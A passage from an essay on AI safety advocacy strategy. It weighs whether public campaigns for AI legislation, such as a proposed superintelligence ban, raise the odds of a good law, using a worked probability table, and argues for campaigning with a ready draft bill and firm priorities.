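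Sobel's bill would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligence, but a company that starts a training run doesn't know exactly what it will produce. An enforceable ban would therefore need an earlier, measurable limit, which could go out of date as compute thresholds have.

### Winning attention and winning a good law

Public attention is most useful for stopping a bill. The senators who rejected the moratorium on state laws only had to agree that they disliked it, whereas to pass a law they would have to agree on what it should do.

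Suppose that with little public attention, Congress has a 20 per cent chance of passing an AI law, and a law it passes has a 70 per cent chance of being good. A campaign raises the chance of passage to 60 per cent, but politicians write the law in a hurry, so its chance of being good falls to 30 per cent. If the campaigners have a careful draft ready, the law's chance of being good is 50 per cent.

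| | Chance of a good law | Chance of a bad law |
|---|---|---|
| Little attention | 14% | 6% |
| Campaign without a draft | 18% | 42% |
| Campaign with a draft | 30% | 30% |

Without a draft, the campaign raises the chance of a good law by 4 percentage points and the chance of a bad one by 36, so it is worthwhile only if a bad law does less than a ninth as much harm as a good law does good. With a draft, that threshold rises to two thirds.

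Leicht's advice to stay quiet assumes that companies will compromise in private. He accepts that if they refuse all regulation, advocates have good reason to go to the public, and he warns companies that this could lead to worse rules for them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* goes further, arguing that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. A movement against AI is growing whether or not safety advocates join it, so if they stay quiet, others will write its demands.

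It is better to campaign with a drafted bill and decide in advance which parts of it matter most. For example, a group that wants outside inspection of unreleased models could announce that it will oppose any compromise that leaves this out, even one that slows data centre construction. Politicians would then know that they couldn't win the group's support with a law that only looked tough.
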